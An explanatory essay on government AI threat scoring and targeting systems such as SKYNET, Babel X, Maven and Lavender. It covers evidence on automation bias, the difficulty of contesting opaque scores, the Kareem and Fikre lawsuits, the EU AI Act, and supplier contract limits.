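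Training seems to help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point ten aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They changed their answers a little over half as often as 702 young, university-educated members of the public in an earlier survey. They switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. These rates include cases where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so they can't be compared with Holbrook's.

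The cadets' caution would protect a refugee only if the system's label were accurate. The experimenters described both good and bad advice as "extensively tested", and the cadets could not check whether this was true. An official who receives a vendor's score is in the same position unless someone has measured its errors on real cases.

Professional experience may not be enough to spot biased AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some fair and some discriminatory. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not they were biased. That rate could be reasonable for good advice, but it is worrying that it was no lower for biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight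 alone was "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

Disagreeing with a machine can also be more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a guard must write a report to let a low-scoring traveller through, but not to detain him, the score will influence the guard more than Borene intended.

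Sometimes officials leave no room for judgement. Crawford's book describes two programs that Michigan used on people claiming benefits, and they are a much stronger example than IBM's. They did to poor people what she had accused IBM of doing to refugees. One compared claimants with lists of outstanding arrest warrants, wrongly matched more than 19,000 residents between 2012 and 2015, and automatically cut off their food assistance. The other wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people for suspected unemployment fraud, and the state seized tax refunds and took money from wages.

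### Systems in use now

The closest present-day match to what Crawford described in 2016 is probably Babel X, a commercial tool that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to compile social media posts and other public information on travellers who may face further screening. Amnesty International found in CBP's privacy documents that the agency had assigned Babel X specifically to monitoring refugees and asylum seekers. In February 2025 an executive at its maker promoted such tools as a way to find "radicalized groups" and individuals, though a keyword in a post is weak evidence of intent.

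CBP's main screening system, the Automated Targeting System, gathers data on travellers and analyses their risk. Biometric Update's *CBP intelligence platform sits at intersection of border enforcement and domestic surveillance* describes a newer platform built on it, in which officers and analysts combine government records with public sources and write intelligence reports for the whole Department of Homeland Security. People therefore review the material, but someone who reads a finished report may be unable to tell how weak the original match was. There seems to be no published error rate for either Babel X or the targeting system.

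The United States has used the Maven Smart System extensively in its war against Iran. Maven combines image recognition with other data to identify targets, and Kahn and colleagues report that it gets information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had during the Iraq war. Commanders still make the decision, but there are far fewer people to notice a mistake. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that how well the system performs in battle is largely hidden from the public.

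The Israeli military has used Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Lavender is closer to SKYNET because it picks out people. Early reports said operators had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was setting that level, before anyone looked at a name. An officer reviewing a single case cannot see how many false alarms that decision allowed.

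## Can a person challenge a threat score?

A border officer might turn a traveller away because a program gave her a high threat score. To challenge the score, she has to find out how the program calculated it, but official secrecy or the method's complexity may stop her. Both cause opacity, which means that the people affected by a decision cannot learn how it was made.

Disclosing the method would not make it simpler. Suppose a random forest like SKYNET's has labelled a woman a threat, and the government gives her lawyer the whole file. It contains 80 numbers about her phone and 500 decision trees, 410 of which labelled her a threat. She can check the numbers, but the file contains no reason for the label. An expert could change one number, rerun the forest, and find that making more calls would have halved her score. That would explain what raised the score, but it would not show that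 people who make few calls are dangerous.

A simple method doesn't help her either if it is secret. A program might flag everyone who has visited Peshawar and paid cash for a one-way ticket. She could quickly explain her trip, perhaps with photographs of a cousin's wedding there, but only if someone told her the rule.

### Why privacy law misses prediction

All 80 numbers in her file may be correct, and if they are, a right to correct her data is useless to her. *Big Data and Due Process*, a 2013 working paper by Crawford and Schultz that became their 2014 law review article, calls this kind of problem a "predictive privacy harm". The harm comes from what an organisation infers about a person, which may be something she never disclosed. The paper's main example is the American retailer Target, which guessed from shopping records which of its customers were pregnant. The customers presumably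 knew that Target recorded their purchases. But Target had never collected information about pregnancy, so privacy rules did not require it to notify anyone or ask for consent.

American privacy law mostly regulates the collection, processing and disclosure of information. Such rules work if someone can tell at the time that the information is sensitive. Crawford and Schultz imagine the FBI combining crime records from many local police forces and then predicting that a particular street is likely to house sex offenders. No police force could have warned the residents when it sent its records, because the FBI had not yet made the prediction. Likewise, a call record in Faisalabad is harmless until someone compares it with a courier's.

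They proposed to regulate the decision instead, borrowing from due process, the legal principle that the state must give a person notice and a fair hearing before it takes away life, liberty or property. Notice would tell people what kind of prediction an organisation was making about them and from what general sources. It would also give them a way to get the audit trail, a record of the data and method behind the result. At a hearing, they could examine the data and method and correct the record. The adjudicator could have no financial interest in the outcome, and would check that the people who designed the system were not also running it on individuals. A person could demand more of these protections for more serious decisions, with law enforcement near the top of the scale and advertising near the bottom.

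Crawford and Schultz wrote mainly about private companies, which have no constitutional duty to provide due process. The US government already has that duty, so the difficulty with its threat scores is enforcement. The proposal has a larger gap for SKYNET, because American courts generally do not extend due process to foreigners abroad who lack a substantial connection to the United States. That must describe nearly everyone behind the 55 million selectors. The proposed oversight would also cover only the fairness of the process, not the result, so a person might win her case and still have the same score.

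Crawford probably argued again in Berlin that older models of privacy were struggling, since the programme entry promised to explain why. There is little evidence that she again proposed due process as a remedy. TIB's index tags the talk with "Process (computing)" and "Right angle" at 42:51. The tagging software mislabelled ads as automatic differentiation, so it could have derived these tags from "due process" and "rights". But both tags also appear in other parts of the talk, and the conference's interview mentions neither notice nor a hearing.

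### Seeing the file

Later in 2016, in *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford asked whether anyone can really open a black box, and whether opening it would be enough. They described ten limits to transparency. One is that people can see a system without understanding it, as the traveller would with her 500 trees. Another is that disclosure changes little if the person who receives it has no power to make anyone respond. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience for what its owners disclose. The traveller is a poor audience for a random forest, but a statistician working for a court could be a good one. These are reasons to supplement disclosure, not to replace it with secrecy.

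IBM's Andrew Borene compared the threat score to a credit score, and Americans have a legal right to challenge the information behind their credit scores. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell her so, and she can get a copy of the report. If she disputes an entry, the credit bureau has to investigate, usually within 30 days, and delete what it cannot verify.

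| | US borrower | US citizen on the No Fly List | Person in Pakistan scored by SKYNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the decision | Yes, from the lender | At the airport, or by asking after a refusal | No |
| Sees the evidence | Yes, the credit report | At best an unclassified summary | No |
| Can dispute it | Yes, with a deadline for the reply | Yes, by petition to the government | No |
| Sees how the method works | Only the main factors | No | Only through a leak |

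Even a borrower's rights mostly cover only the data behind a score. Citron and Pasquale (2014) pointed out in *The Scored Society* that credit law focuses on a person's credit history and not on how companies derive scores from it. They wanted regulators to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to have a real chance to challenge a score that puts them in the wrong category. Credit law is therefore a reasonable model for dealing with secrecy but a weak one for complexity.

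### Zaidan and Kareem go to court

Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom the NSA's slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda, tried to challenge that label in an American court. He sued in March 2017 with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria. Both believed they were on what they called the Kill List, which named people US officials had approved for lethal strikes. Zaidan relied on the leaked slides. Kareem had no score to cite, but said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in the summer of 2016. They wanted the court to take them off the list, or at least to order the government to hear them first.

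Two legal obstacles decided the case, standing and the state secrets privilege. Standing is the right to bring a case. A plaintiff has it only if he can show a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and it can end a case even if the plaintiff has standing.

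| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | District court | Zaidan lacks standing; Kareem has it, and three of his six claims go ahead |
| September 2019 | District court | Kareem's case dismissed because of state secrets |
| January 2021 | Appeals court | Kareem lacks standing; the 2019 ruling no longer stands |
| November 2021 | Supreme Court | Declines to hear Kareem's appeal |

In 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the government's argument that Zaidan could not rely on a leaked classified document. She assumed that his name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but found nothing to connect that list with the Kill List. Zaidan had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. He did not appeal.

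Collyer thought Kareem's five escapes made his claim plausible. She let his constitutional claims proceed but dismissed his claims that officials had broken statutes or their own policy. Those, she ruled, were political questions that the Constitution leaves to the other branches. Kareem then asked whether the United States had targeted him, on what facts and by what process. The government invoked the privilege, and Collyer read its classified declarations in private.

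In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the government's claim of state secrets privilege. The privilege is absolute, so a judge who is satisfied that real secrets are at stake cannot weigh them against the plaintiff's interest, even if that interest is his life. Without the evidence, Kareem could not prove that anyone had targeted him, and Collyer dismissed the case. During settlement talks, the government had offered to consider a written statement from him. He refused and asked to see its information first, because otherwise he would have had to answer an accusation without knowing what it was.

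Henderson (2021) wrote for three appeals court judges in *Kareem v. Haspel* that Kareem had not plausibly shown that any of the strikes was American or aimed at him. Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the same region, and two of the strikes had hit the office of a network that reported the rebels' views, which gave the Syrian government a motive. Kareem had said that one missile was a Hellfire, which American drones carry, but his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain. The court ended the case on that ground, setting aside Collyer's 2019 ruling without deciding whether she was right about state secrets. The Supreme Court turned Kareem down ten months later, the campaign group Reprieve reported in *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021).

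Henderson's reading of the facts is reasonable, because many people in Aleppo and Idlib could have given a similar account of that summer. But only the government could supply the missing facts, and Kareem lost before he could obtain them. He could describe strikes but had no document, whereas Zaidan could show that he had been labelled but not that he had been targeted in a strike. Crawford and Schultz had anticipated this problem and wanted a regulator to investigate complaints, partly because a single plaintiff may be unable to show harm without evidence that only a lawsuit would produce.

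None of these rulings decided what process the government owes a citizen before it adds him to such a list. A prisoner can at least use habeas corpus to make the government justify his detention. Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF* notes that the law has no precise parallel for someone the government is trying to kill.

### The No Fly List

People whom the government bars from flying have done somewhat better, since they can easily show an injury. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. By his account, two FBI agents at the US embassy told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused. He says the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued from Sweden, and in 2016 the government took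 him off the list and argued that this left the courts nothing to decide.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government could not end Yonas Fikre's lawsuit by promising not to put him back on the No Fly List based on the information it then had. The government had not disclosed why it listed him, so he could not know whether attending the same mosque might put him back on the list. The justices held that a defendant who stops doing something after being sued must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume. In August 2025, a federal appeals court relied on this ruling to revive a former airman's challenge, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

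The decision lets such cases continue but gives the plaintiffs no right to see any evidence. *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward*, published by Papers, Please!, notes that the justices did not rule on state secrets. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that nothing in the ruling required the government to disclose classified information. According to Law & Crime, he warned that revealing the grounds for a listing could expose the country to attack. More than a decade after Fikre's trip to Sudan, no court had decided whether the government had listed him lawfully.

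### Would notice warn the guilty?

Alito's worry is the best argument against giving people notice of a threat score. A courier who learned that his phone had a high score would throw it away. If he also learned that the classifier flagged phones that rarely made calls, he would make more calls, and so would every other courier he told. In Kareem's case, the heads of defence and intelligence added that confirming or denying a single name could expose sources, and that terrorists could learn even from knowing which methods the government had chosen not to use. Reassuring only the people who were not on a list would not work either, because everyone else would learn from the officials' silence that they were on one.

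This argument is strong while officials are only watching someone, but much weaker once an airline has refused him a seat, because he then knows that somebody suspects him. Kareem had said in open court that he thought the United States was trying to kill him, so confirmation would have been little surprise to him. The risk to sources remained, and any remedy has to address it too.

One possible answer is a security-cleared lawyer, who reads the secret evidence and argues for the client without showing it to him. Kareem asked for something similar, based on the rules for criminal trials. Under those rules, the government can replace classified evidence with a summary but must drop the charges if it will not disclose what the defence needs. Collyer refused because the rules do not apply when a citizen sues the government. An American on trial for terrorism can therefore demand more of the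 evidence than one who fears that the government will kill him. The government also opposes sharing secret evidence with cleared lawyers in No Fly List cases. Prelogar (2024), then its chief advocate before the Supreme Court, wrote in Fikre's case that the government would show some classified material to a judge in private but would not share it with cleared counsel.

Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s, and generally forbids them to discuss the secret evidence with their clients. This makes it easier for them to challenge a method than to find an innocent explanation. An advocate for Zaidan could have asked the analysts how they tested the classifier and whether they had any evidence against him apart from his contacts as a reporter, but she could not have asked him why he went to Peshawar.

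A hearing held after the state has acted would avoid warning anyone in advance. It is a fair compromise for a missed flight or a frozen bank account, because the state can undo most of the damage. But it is no use to the victim of a mistaken strike, and people under secret surveillance may never learn that there was anything to contest.

Independent audits of error rates avoid the problem of notice, because the auditor doesn't have to notify the people in the sample. Suppose one in ten flagged phones really belonged to a courier. By investigating 100 flagged phones chosen at random, an auditor could establish that the share was probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to show that nobody should act on the score alone. The auditor would need evidence independent of the government's watchlists, which may be wrong, as Zaidan says his entry is.

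Such figures would also help judges. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have decided how much process a person is due by weighing her interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. An audit can measure a classifier's risk of error, but it cannot show whether a particular traveller has been misclassified, so it can supplement a hearing but not replace it. Crawford and Schultz proposed a neutral arbiter who would both examine the system routinely and hear complaints when security ruled out disclosure to the person concerned. For threat scores, this is the most promising part of their proposal, provided that the arbiter can see classified files and order an agency to correct them.

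### European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. The first is social scoring, in which a system rates people over time by their behaviour or personality and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated part of life. The second is predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

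The word "solely" narrows the ban. It would probably cover a score that predicted terrorism only from someone's taste in DJs, but probably not IBM's proposal to compare refugees with records of forged passports and war deaths. The Act classes systems that assess the security risk of people at a border as "high-risk", which means that authorities may use them if they meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A person seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, subject to exceptions in other laws. But the public cannot see the part of the EU's database where border and police agencies register their systems. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for border and police systems to as late as December 2027.

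None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of SKYNET would be exempt, even if a private contractor ran it. The traveller's rights therefore depend on which agency scored her and for what purpose, and she may have no way of finding out.

### Limits in a supplier's contract

A company that sells AI to the state can try to restrict its use by contract. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California treated one version of the designation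 as retaliation for the company's speech, but a federal appeals court let a parallel designation stand.

Even if Anthropic had got its terms, they would have been a poor substitute for due process. The surveillance clause covered only Americans, so it would not have protected Zaidan or anyone else whose phone SKYNET scored in Pakistan. A supplier may also be unable to see what a customer does on classified networks, and the customer can switch to a less demanding competitor. Such a contract might prevent some scores from being created, but it doesn't give a person who already has one the right to see or contest it.
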